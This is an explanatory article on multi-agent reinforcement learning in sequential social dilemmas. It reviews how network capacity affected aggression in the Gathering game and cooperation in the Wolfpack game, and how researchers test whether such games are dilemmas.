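# Agent capacity and aggression in sequential social dilemmas for deep reinforcement learners

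## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the question of capacity

For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of software agents to play two simple video games and varied the size of each agent's neural network. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in Gathering, where two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play, but hunted together more in Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey. The researchers attributed the difference to which behaviour was harder to learn in each game.

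The results raise the question of whether agents become more cooperative as they become more capable. A more capable agent should be better at finding arrangements that benefit everyone, but also at taking advantage of others. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that much AI research had focused on the intelligence of individual agents. They called for work on social intelligence, the ability of groups to cooperate effectively, and warned that cooperative skill can be hard to separate from skill at coercion and competition. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who tested pairs of coding agents working on the same software in *CooperBench*, still called it an open question whether strong individual capabilities lead to effective cooperation.

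### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant's interest conflicts with the group's. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, describes two suspects held in separate cells, with enough evidence to imprison each for one year. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year whatever the other does, but both suspects serve a year less if they both stay silent than if they both testify.

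Game theory, the mathematical study of such interactions, reduces the story to a table with two actions per player, cooperate (here, stay silent) and defect (testify). Four payoffs fill the table:

- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.

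Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy four conditions, in a formulation they take from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than being the victim of a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim.
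4. T > R, or P > S, or both: at least one motive to defect exists.

The third condition rules out games in which the players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other. For example, if R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7, two players who took turns would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each would get from steady mutual cooperation.

The fourth condition involves two separate motives to defect. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. *Fear* is the loss that a player avoids by defecting against a defector, P − S. Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states explicitly that it does not use them to mean feelings. Three classic games combine the motives differently. The table below gives the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, and a positive number in either of the last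 two columns means that the motive is present.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear operate, so defection yields more whatever the other player does. Only greed operates in Chicken, which is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Holding course against a driver who swerves yields 4 instead of 3, but against one who also holds course it yields 0 instead of 1. Only fear operates in Stag Hunt, where two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt the stag does better to join in, since that yields 4 instead of 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag while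 the partner goes after a hare gets nothing.

### What a single choice leaves out

In a payoff table, cooperation and defection are single actions, and each player chooses one. But two fishing crews that share a bay each make hundreds of small choices over a season about where to go and when to stop, and only the overall pattern of those choices counts as cooperation or defection.

Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that the table leaves out, and the bay has them all. The dilemma extends over time. "Cooperative" describes a *policy*, an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, rather than a single action. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, since a crew can overfish a little. The choices are only roughly simultaneous, because one crew can see what the other has started to do and respond. And each crew sees only part of the bay and part of what the other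 is doing.

The table also leaves out how hard each choice is to carry out. In a matrix game (a game that such a table fully describes), a player who picks "defect" defects perfectly and at once. In other settings, players have to learn how to cooperate or defect. Letting a partner through a narrow corridor means standing aside at the right moment, and blocking a rival there also requires coordinating with the rival's movements. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore has to work out whether to cooperate while it is still learning how, and one behaviour may be much harder to learn than the other. Adjusting R, P, S and T cannot represent this. Leibo and colleagues instead proposed the *sequential social dilemma*, a game of many steps in which whole policies replace the two single actions and their long-run payoffs satisfy the same four inequalities.

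### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time-step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to Atari 2600 games, where the observation was the screen image, the actions were the legal moves and the reward was the change in score. Nobody tells the agent which move was right, and the points that a good move earns may arrive thousands of steps later, mixed up with the effects of everything the agent did in between.

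The agent's aim is a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time. Rewards in the distant future usually count for less, and a number between 0 and 1, the *discount factor* γ, sets how much less. The quantity to maximise, the return, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. At γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing, and an agent trained that way has little reason to learn anything that pays off slowly.

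When more than one learner acts in the same world, the setting becomes a *Markov game*. The game has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions. An observation function gives each player its own, possibly partial, view of the current state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the players' actions, and each player has its own reward function. The game is named after the mathematician Andrey Markov because earlier history affects what happens next only through the current state. A player's long-run payoff is the expected return from its own rewards, and it depends on every player's policy because all their actions affect the state. A matrix game is the smallest special case, with a single state that both players see in full.

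*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts Markov games by how the players' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. All other games, including social dilemmas, are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

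### The deep Q-network

The 2017 agents learned with a deep Q-network, the method Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari games. The method uses a function Q(o, a) to estimate the return an agent can expect if it takes action a after observation o and acts as well as it can from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values can pick the action with the highest value without further planning, so learning consists of improving these estimates.

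The improvement rests on a simple identity, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Whenever the agent takes action a after observation o, receives reward r and then observes o′, it can check its old estimate against this identity and correct it:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

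The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. Inside the brackets, max Q(o′, a′) is the highest estimate among all actions a′ that the agent could take next. The sum r + γ max Q(o′, a′) is the target, a new estimate that includes the observed reward r. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the error, and the learning rate α, a small positive number, sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The target is 3.97, the error is 1.97, and the new estimate is 2.197.

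In a very small world, the agent could keep all its Q-values in a table. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that tables don't work for larger problems, because there can be too many states (the board game Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰) and because an entry improves only when the agent visits that exact state. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the squared error between estimate and target. Because the same weights produce the values for every observation, what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

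An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. So during training it takes a random action with probability ε and the apparently best action otherwise, a rule called epsilon-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, which makes play entirely random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames.

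The other part is a stored batch of experience, often called a "replay buffer". The agent records each transition (what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next) and trains on random samples from the buffer, so each transition can contribute to many updates. Consecutive moments of play are very similar, and random sampling avoids training on them in sequence. It also guards against a feedback loop described by Mnih and colleagues, in which an agent that currently favors moving left gathers data mostly from the left-hand side and may get stuck in a poor policy. The buffer has a limited size, so new transitions replace old ones.

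### Independent learners

Each agent in the 2017 experiments had its own network and learned from its own reward. Such *independent learners* treat the other agent as part of the environment, like the walls and the apples. They can respond to what they see the other agent do, but they do not reason about what it is learning or how their own behaviour will affect that learning. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality. They wanted to know what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given learning rule, not which rule agents ought to follow.

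Under this simplification, when one agent's policy changes, the other's environment changes too, so an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Because of this non-stationarity, the usual mathematical guarantees that Q-learning will settle on the right values no longer hold. Constantly renewing the stored batch helps somewhat, since it replaces records of how the partner used to behave with more recent ones.

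Independent learning can also bias the outcome of a dilemma before either agent has learned much. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Stag Hunt in which two hare hunters get 2 each, with the other payoffs as in the table above. Early in training, the partner acts almost at random, so hunting the stag yields 4 or 0 equally often, an average of 2, while hunting the hare averages 2.5. Each agent shifts towards the hare, which makes the stag an even worse choice for the other. Both can end up with 2 when both could have had 4, even though neither could gain by exploiting the other.

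### Capacity and capability

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and their units are *hidden units*.

The number of hidden units limits how complicated a function the network can represent. A network with a single hidden layer can provably approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy if it has enough hidden units. With few units, it can represent only cruder functions. For a Q-network, this means a cruder policy, which may treat situations alike when they call for different actions. Leibo and colleagues therefore interpret the number of hidden units as an agent's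 "cognitive capacity", which their plain-language account describes as the capacity to implement more complex strategies. Here, *agent capacity* means the size of the network that an agent learns with. The number of units is only a rough measure even of this, because their arrangement also matters. Albrecht and colleagues note that a deeper network can outperform a shallower one with the same number of weights.

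*Capability* is broader than capacity: it is how well an agent does what it is trying to do. It depends on capacity, but also on the length of training, the learning algorithm, the discount factor and how much the agent can observe. A large network after ten minutes of training may play worse than a small one after a day. An experimenter sets capacity in advance but can only measure capability by performance on some task, and the choice of task and score can determine in advance how capability relates to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that learns to exploit a steady cooperator raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4, so it has become more capable if scored by its own reward but less capable if scored by the total.

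Research on language-model agents uses "capacity" in yet other ways. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, focuses on the strength of a model's reasoning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) is designed to separate competence from cooperation experimentally, because an agent that fails to help may have been unable to do the task or may have understood it and still not helped. The 2017 comparison was narrower than any of these, since it changed the number of hidden units. Applying its findings about larger networks to more capable agents requires a further argument about what the extra units allowed the agents to learn.

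## The Gathering and Wolfpack games and how agents were trained in them

Leibo and colleagues built Gathering and Wolfpack in the same two-dimensional grid world and trained the agents in both games with the same learning method and default settings. The games differed in how a player could earn rewards.

### The grid world and the default agent

At each time-step, every player chooses one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. Steps are relative to the direction the player is facing. The beam travels straight ahead, so an agent has to turn before it can hit something beside it.

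Each agent sees only part of the map, as a small colour image that covers 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to each side. The image shows nothing behind the agent. It turns when the agent turns, which takes a step. In the image, the agent itself is blue, its teammates are light blue and its opponents are red.

The image is 16 by 21 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the Q-network receives 1,008 numbers. It passes them through two hidden layers of 32 units each and outputs eight values, one per action. If every unit takes input from the whole layer before it, the network has about 33,600 adjustable weights. The agent chooses each action from the current image alone, so when a rival walks out of view, the agent has no record of where the rival went.

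The other defaults concern time and learning:

| Setting | Default | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | The game then starts again |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | A reward 69 steps away counts for half |
| Exploration rate ε | Falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 | Every action is random at first, one in ten at the end |
| Stored experience | 100,000 transitions | About 100 episodes of play |

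### Gathering

In Gathering, two players share a map where apples grow. A player who collects an apple receives a reward of 1, and the apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps, N_apple. A player hit twice by the other's beam is tagged and drops out of the game for N_tagged steps. The hits themselves don't change either player's reward. Leibo and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that an agent tags its rival to get time alone with the apples.

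To attack, an agent has to get the rival into its line of fire, shoot, keep the rival in line or find it again, shoot a second time and go back to the apples. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used a similar beam in a later game and described its drawback as the apples that the attacker misses while chasing and aiming.

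In their first experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied two delays in Gathering, the time before an apple returns (N_apple) and the time before a tagged player returns (N_tagged). They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 episodes, under many combinations of the two delays, then compared how often the agents fired. Researchers who reuse the game choose their own delays. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) uses 40 frames for apples and 20 for tagged players. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) sets both delays to 25 steps and puts ten players on a larger map.

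Agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly than where they were plentiful, and more often where tagged players were removed for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

A rough calculation shows why a longer removal makes attack more attractive. Suppose an agent collects *s* apples per step while its rival is present and *a* apples per step when it is alone, and suppose an attack takes *c* steps in which it collects nothing. The attack costs *c* × *s* apples. Each step of the rival's absence then brings in an extra *a* − *s*. Attacking pays when

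N_tagged × (a − s) > c × s

With illustrative values of *s* = 0.2, *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 10, the attacker loses 2 apples by attacking. It then gains 1 apple if the rival stays away for 5 steps, for a net loss of 1, or 5 apples if the rival stays away for 25 steps, for a net gain of 3.

The removal time gives agents a reason to attack, because it hurts the tagged player and benefits the attacker, although Leibo and colleagues' name for it, "conflict-cost", makes it sound like a deterrent. Either player can be tagged, so a long removal also gives an agent a reason to fire first to protect itself.

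Regrowth time affects the difference between *a* and *s*. When apples are scarce, every apple the rival takes is one the agent could have had. When apples grow back faster than a single agent can collect them, the rival doesn't reduce the number the agent collects, so *a* equals *s* and the left side of the inequality is zero. Even a very long removal then doesn't make up for the steps spent aiming. Leibo and colleagues give this as the reason agents did not learn to attack in the most abundant settings.

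They attribute aggression to scarcity or long removals in one passage, and to the combination of the two in another. The inequality supports the combination, because its left side is a product. Even when apples are scarce, an agent has little reason to shoot a rival that will be back in two steps.

### Beam use as a measure of aggression

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by an agent's *beam-use rate*, the number of times it fired its beam divided by the number of steps in which both players were in the game. If an agent fires 80 times in a 1,000-step episode, and at least one player is out of the game for 200 of those steps, the rate is 80/800, or 0.1. Dividing by all 1,000 steps would give 0.08, and longer removals would then lower the rate because agents would have less time with anyone to shoot at.

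Firing is a reasonable sign of defection here because apples grow back on a fixed timer. Eating them never reduces the later supply, so a player who only collects apples does the other no lasting harm. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name Gathering for a different game, by Perolat and colleagues, in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent in that game can therefore ruin the shared supply without firing.

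Wang and colleagues provide some support for the measure. They trained some policies to maximize only their own reward and others to also count the other player's reward at half weight. They then trained a separate network to estimate how cooperative a player was from its moves. They report that in Gathering, the network relied mainly on how often the player fired.

The beam-use rate counts all shots, whether or not they hit. An agent that misses with ten shots in 100 steps does no damage, yet its rate is about five times that of an agent that removes its rival with two hits. This matters when comparing agents of different skill, since a more accurate agent needs fewer shots. Random exploration also adds some firing. With ε at 0.1 and eight actions, an agent fires by accident about once in 80 steps, even if it has learned never to attack.

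Perolat and colleagues used a different measure, "peace", which is the number of players in the game, averaged over all steps. With two players, it is 2 if neither ever tags the other, and it falls as players spend more time out of the game. Missed shots don't affect it. But it would have been a poor measure for the 2017 experiment, because it depends directly on the removal time, which Leibo and colleagues were varying. Ten successful attacks take away 50 player-steps when each removal lasts 5 steps and 250 when each lasts 25, even though the attacker's behavior is the same.

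A low beam-use rate also doesn't mean that the players share the apples well. In Gallego's ten-player version, a simple program that always walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step for the whole group, while the best programs written by a language model collected 4.59. When the model received measures of the group's outcomes along with the reward, it wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not attack. These programs would have a beam-use rate of zero, the same as the simple program, even though they coordinate the players instead of sending them after the same apples.

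### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves that chase a third player, the prey. The hunt ends when either wolf touches the prey, and the rewards depend on which wolves are within a certain distance of it at that moment, called the *capture radius*. If only one wolf is within the radius, it receives r_lone and the other gets nothing. If both are, each receives a larger reward, r_team. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward with a story in which a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can defend it better.

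The wolf that reaches the prey first can take r_lone at once, or wait until its partner is close enough and risk losing time or the prey. A lone capture always earns something, so a wolf can do fairly well while ignoring its partner. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) uses a later game of the same name, played on a 10-by-10 grid, in which at least two hunters must stand next to the prey to capture it, so an agent that hunts alone catches nothing. Results from that version show whether agents can coordinate, but not whether they would choose to if hunting alone also earned a reward.

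In their second experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the team bonus, measured as the ratio r_team/r_lone. Wolves made more of their captures together when either was larger.

The effect of the bonus again depends on reward per unit of time. Suppose a wolf hunting alone makes a capture every 20 steps, and hunting together takes 30. Joint hunting then yields more reward per step only if r_team is more than 1.5 times r_lone. A larger radius makes joint hunting quicker, since the partner doesn't have to come so close. If it cut the time for a joint capture from 30 steps to 24, r_team would only have to be more than 1.2 times r_lone.

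Leibo and colleagues observed two styles of cooperative hunting. In one, the wolves first found each other and then hunted the prey together. In the other, a wolf found the prey first and waited to capture it until its partner arrived. The first style requires the wolves to stay together while they search, and the second requires a wolf to keep track of the prey and resist an immediate reward until its partner is near. The rules don't specify either style, and both earn the same bonus.

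### Joint captures as a measure of cooperation

The measure of defection in Wolfpack is the *lone-wolf capture rate*, which is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. With two wolves, this is the share of captures at which only one wolf was present. If a pair makes 100 captures and both wolves are within the radius for 70 of them, the average is 1.7 and the rate is 0.3.

The rate depends only on where the wolves were, not on how they got there. Two wolves chasing the same prey will tend to end up near it, and so near each other, even if neither responds to the other. The area within the capture radius is a diamond, and on a grid a diamond of radius *k* covers 2*k*² + 2*k* + 1 squares, which is 25 for a radius of 3 and 85 for a radius of 6. Enlarging the radius therefore turns some lone captures into joint ones without any change in the wolves' behaviour, which could account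 for part of the radius effect in the second experiment. The bonus effect is better evidence of learned cooperation, because changing the bonus does not change which captures count as joint.

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, show how far apart joint captures and teamwork can be. They trained two predators to hunt two prey on small grids, using tables of values instead of neural networks. As in Wolfpack, one predator could make a capture alone, but there was no bonus for a joint one. The researchers then compared the trained predators with predators that moved at random against the same trained prey. On a 5-by-5 grid, they tested 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina:

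- In 20 of the 24, the trained predators were both close to the captured prey more often than the random ones.
- In 21, they were less likely to stand on opposite sides of the prey, because they mostly approached from the same direction.
- In only two did the pair gain from hunting together, in the sense of capturing more than each predator's results with a random partner would predict. Even these gains disappeared when the predators stopped making occasional random moves.

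Atif and colleagues note that two predators each chasing the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Their result does not show that the 2017 wolves hunted this way, since those wolves earned more for a joint capture and some waited for a partner, which a wolf merely chasing the prey would not have done. But the lone-wolf capture rate alone is not enough to distinguish hunting together from chasing the prey independently.

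High scores don't show that agents are coordinating either. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) trained three predators to hunt a faster prey, rewarding all three whenever any one touched it. To test whether the predators responded to one another, the researchers made one stop hunting and follow an unrelated path, then checked whether its movements still influenced the others. The trained predators earned far more than simple ones that always headed straight for the prey, but influenced each other hardly more than the simple ones did. Predators linked by simulated springs, which forced them to coordinate, influenced each other strongly but earned much less than the trained ones.

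The lone-wolf capture rate also doesn't reflect how many captures a pair makes. A pair that makes only one capture in an episode, and makes it together, has a rate of 0, while a pair with 40 joint captures and 10 lone ones has a rate of 0.2 and counts as less cooperative.

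## How the games were tested for being social dilemmas

Firing at a rival in Gathering or hunting alone in Wolfpack counts as defection only if the game is a social dilemma, which depends on what that behaviour and its alternative earn against each other. Neither game has a payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs from play.

### The definition

A *sequential social dilemma* consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies that do not overlap, one cooperative and one defecting. Take a policy c from the cooperative set and a policy d from the defecting set, and write V(x, y) for the expected long-run return of a player who follows x while the other follows y, starting from a given state. The four payoffs are then

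- R = V(c, c)
- P = V(d, d)
- S = V(c, d)
- T = V(d, c)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting states, these payoffs satisfy the same four inequalities as in a matrix game.

Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so the test needs a rule for sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones. Leibo and colleagues propose choosing a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and setting two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those that score above the upper one count as defecting. With hypothetical thresholds of 2 and 10 percent for how often an agent fires its beam, an agent that fires in 1 percent of steps cooperates and one that fires in 15 percent defects. An agent that fires in 5 percent of steps falls into neither group, so the test excludes its rewards.

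### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

In the experiments themselves, the researchers sorted policies by the conditions that had produced them. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Train agents under many settings. In Gathering, the cooperative set came from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting set from settings with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, a large capture radius and team bonus supplied the cooperators, and a small radius and bonus the defectors.
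2. Choose a setting to test, such as one particular pair of delays in Gathering.
3. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player.
4. Play the policies against each other in that setting and enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
6. Check the inequalities, then classify the game by its greed (T − R) and fear (P − S).

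The result is an *empirical payoff matrix* for a player who chooses once, at the start, whether to follow a peaceful policy or an aggressive one throughout. It comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a wider method that replaces a game too large to solve with a small table of simulated results.

The policies in the matrix may have been trained in a different setting from the one being tested. For example, an agent that learned to shoot where apples were scarce may be playing where they are plentiful. The matrix shows what these policies earn in the tested setting, but agents trained there might learn to behave differently.

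### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They stand for the average number of apples a player collects per episode in four versions of Gathering.

| Version | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 130 | 70 | 30 | 30 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| B | 100 | 40 | 95 | 70 | −5 | 30 | Stag Hunt |
| C | 100 | 60 | 130 | 50 | 30 | −10 | Chicken |
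| D | 100 | 80 | 95 | 70 | −5 | −10 | No dilemma |

In version A, two peaceful players collect 100 apples each (R), and two attackers collect 70 each (P). When only one player attacks, the attacker collects 130 (T) and the peaceful player collects 40 (S). R is larger than P and S, and 2R (200) is larger than T + S (170). A player collects 30 more apples by attacking, whatever the other player does.

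In version B, an attacker spends so long aiming that it ends up with only 95. A player now does best to stay peaceful if the other player is peaceful, but still does better to fight if it expects an attack. In version C, two players who attack each other lose so much that each ends up with 50, while the victim of a one-sided attack gets 60. Version D satisfies the first three inequalities, but a player has no reason to attack.

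### What the test found

Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was present because an attacker could remove its rival and take all the apples. Fear was present because a peaceful player facing an attacker earned less than each player did when both attacked, so S was smaller than P. According to Leibo and colleagues, two attackers typically took turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an attacker never got that time.

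Wolfpack produced all three types, which its capture rule allows. A wolf that waits for a partner who never comes may lose the prey, which is a reason for fear. But a wolf that stays close to a selfish partner still receives the team reward when the partner catches the prey, which could make S larger than P.

Other settings were not dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear was present. Both games have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs only in some settings, though the paper's introduction omits this qualification. In Gathering, the delays determine whether the game is a dilemma.

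### The same payoffs with different learning problems

Leibo and colleagues argue that aggression is harder to learn than cooperation in Gathering, while cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. A change in the learner can therefore have opposite effects on behaviour in the two games, even if the versions being compared have identical payoff matrices. A theory that uses only the matrix would have to predict the same behaviour in both.

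Later work with the same procedure supports the general point. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a Stag Hunt for two agents on a 5-by-5 grid. The agents earned 25 each for reaching the stag together. An agent earned 2 for reaching a plant and lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. The researchers made eight variants by fixing or randomising the agents' starting squares, the stag's starting square and the stag's movements. In three of the four variants where the stag moved randomly, the agents learned to go almost exclusively for the plants.

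The researchers then trained new agents for those three variants, first with plants worth nothing and then under the normal rules. These agents did learn to hunt together. The researchers treated them as cooperators and the plant-gatherers as defectors, averaged the rewards over 5,000 episodes per variant, and found that all three variants were Stag Hunts. In the variant with fixed starting squares, two hunters earned about 15.3 each, two gatherers earned about 2 each, and a hunter paired with a gatherer earned less than 0.5.

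With those payoffs, an agent choosing between the two trained policies should hunt if its partner hunts more than about 11 percent of the time. Even in the fully random variant, where two hunters earned only 8.4 each, the threshold is about 19 percent. Agents that learned from scratch still ended up gathering plants. The payoffs created very little temptation to gather, so the difficulty was mostly in learning to hunt a stag that moves unpredictably with a partner that is also still learning.

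Yasir and colleagues make the broader claim that variants with the same type of matrix can lead to very different strategies. Their matrices aren't a direct test of this, because they cover only the three variants in which agents learned to gather.

### How far the matrix depends on the sample

Each entry in the matrix is estimated by averaging a limited number of noisy episodes, as the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that if no entry is wrong by more than ε, and neither player can gain by switching strategies in the estimated game, then neither can gain more than 2ε by switching in the true game.

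Greed and fear are each a difference between two entries, so they too can be wrong by up to 2ε. In version B above, greed is −5. If the true values of R and T were 97 and 98, greed would be 1, and the Stag Hunt would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Playing more episodes reduces this kind of error.

Running more episodes does not fix a poor choice of policies. Suppose half the policies in the defecting set shoot well and collect 130 apples against a peaceful player, while the other half often miss and collect 65. T is then the average, 97.5, and version A becomes a Stag Hunt even though some attackers would gain a lot by attacking. Raising the beam-use threshold could make the problem worse, because accurate policies need to fire less often and might be the first to drop out of the set.

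Sampling also pairs agents that did not train together. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that independent learners can adapt too closely to their training partners. On one small map of a laser-tag game, agents lost 34.2 percent of their reward when paired with unfamiliar agents that had trained in the same way. There was no such loss in a version of Gathering without tagging, where agents hardly needed to respond to each other. The 2017 games did require agents to respond to each other, at least for aiming and joint hunting. Two wolves that learned to hunt with different partners may therefore earn less together than either did in training, which would make R too low.

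A policy that shoots only in response to an attack is also hard to classify. It never fires with a peaceful partner but fires often with an aggressive one, so it has no single level of aggressiveness to compare with a threshold. Counting it as cooperative would probably raise S, because the policy would win some time alone with the apples, and the fear that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering might shrink or vanish.

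### More than two players

With two choices per player, a full payoff table for five players has 32 cells. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram plots the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector as two curves against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear means that the defector's curve is higher when few others cooperate, and greed means that it is higher when many do. A dilemma also requires that players do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than a lone cooperator does among defectors.

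This version drops the condition 2R > T + S, so it can accept games in which two players do best by taking turns exploiting each other.

Hughes and colleagues also define a narrower class, *intertemporal* social dilemmas, in which defecting is the best policy over the next few steps and the harm comes later. Overfishing is an example. Gathering does not fit, because an attacker gives up apples now in the hope of collecting more later.

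The diagram still depends on how researchers obtain cooperators and defectors, and they have done it in several ways:

- Hughes and colleagues changed the rules for some agents. In an orchard game where apples grow back faster near other apples, they stopped the cooperators from picking in sparse areas.
- Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group and defectors on their own rewards.
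- Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used a single language model and told each copy to care either about the whole group or only about its own score.

Similar games can then end up in different classes. In the *SocialJax* version of the orchard game, defecting earned more reward than cooperating when some of the others defected, but less when all the others cooperated, so there was fear without greed. In the version in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), defecting earned more however many others cooperated. The same was true of the language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax*. The three studies also used different maps and rules, so the policies may explain only part of the disagreement.

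Du and colleagues point out that these definitions are also limited to interchangeable players. If one wolf were faster than the other, the two-by-two table would need eight numbers instead of four, and one wolf might face a dilemma while the other did not. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the definition to some unequal cases, including circular ones, in which two players can only benefit each other through a third.

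### Alternative tests

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) use the *price of anarchy*, which lets them avoid sorting policies into two sets. It is the highest total payoff the players could reach divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by switching alone. Any value above 1 indicates a dilemma. In version A above, the best total is 200 and the only equilibrium, where both players attack, yields 140, so the price of anarchy is about 1.43. Version B has the same value, so the measure cannot separate greed from fear. Calculating it also requires finding equilibria, which is hard in a large game.

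The test can still show that a supposed social dilemma isn't one. Duque and colleagues applied it to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk that its designers had presented as a social dilemma. At the default settings, the estimated value was close to 1. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores ended up with about the same wealth and spending on climate protection. A clear dilemma appeared when the researchers made that spending 70 times as effective.

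Willis and colleagues kept the two sets of policies but added the condition that the group's total must rise whenever a player switches from defecting to cooperating. For two players, this means 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. Version B fails this condition because a player who stops fighting an attacker lowers the total from 140 to 135. The grid Stag Hunts of Yasir and colleagues also fail it.

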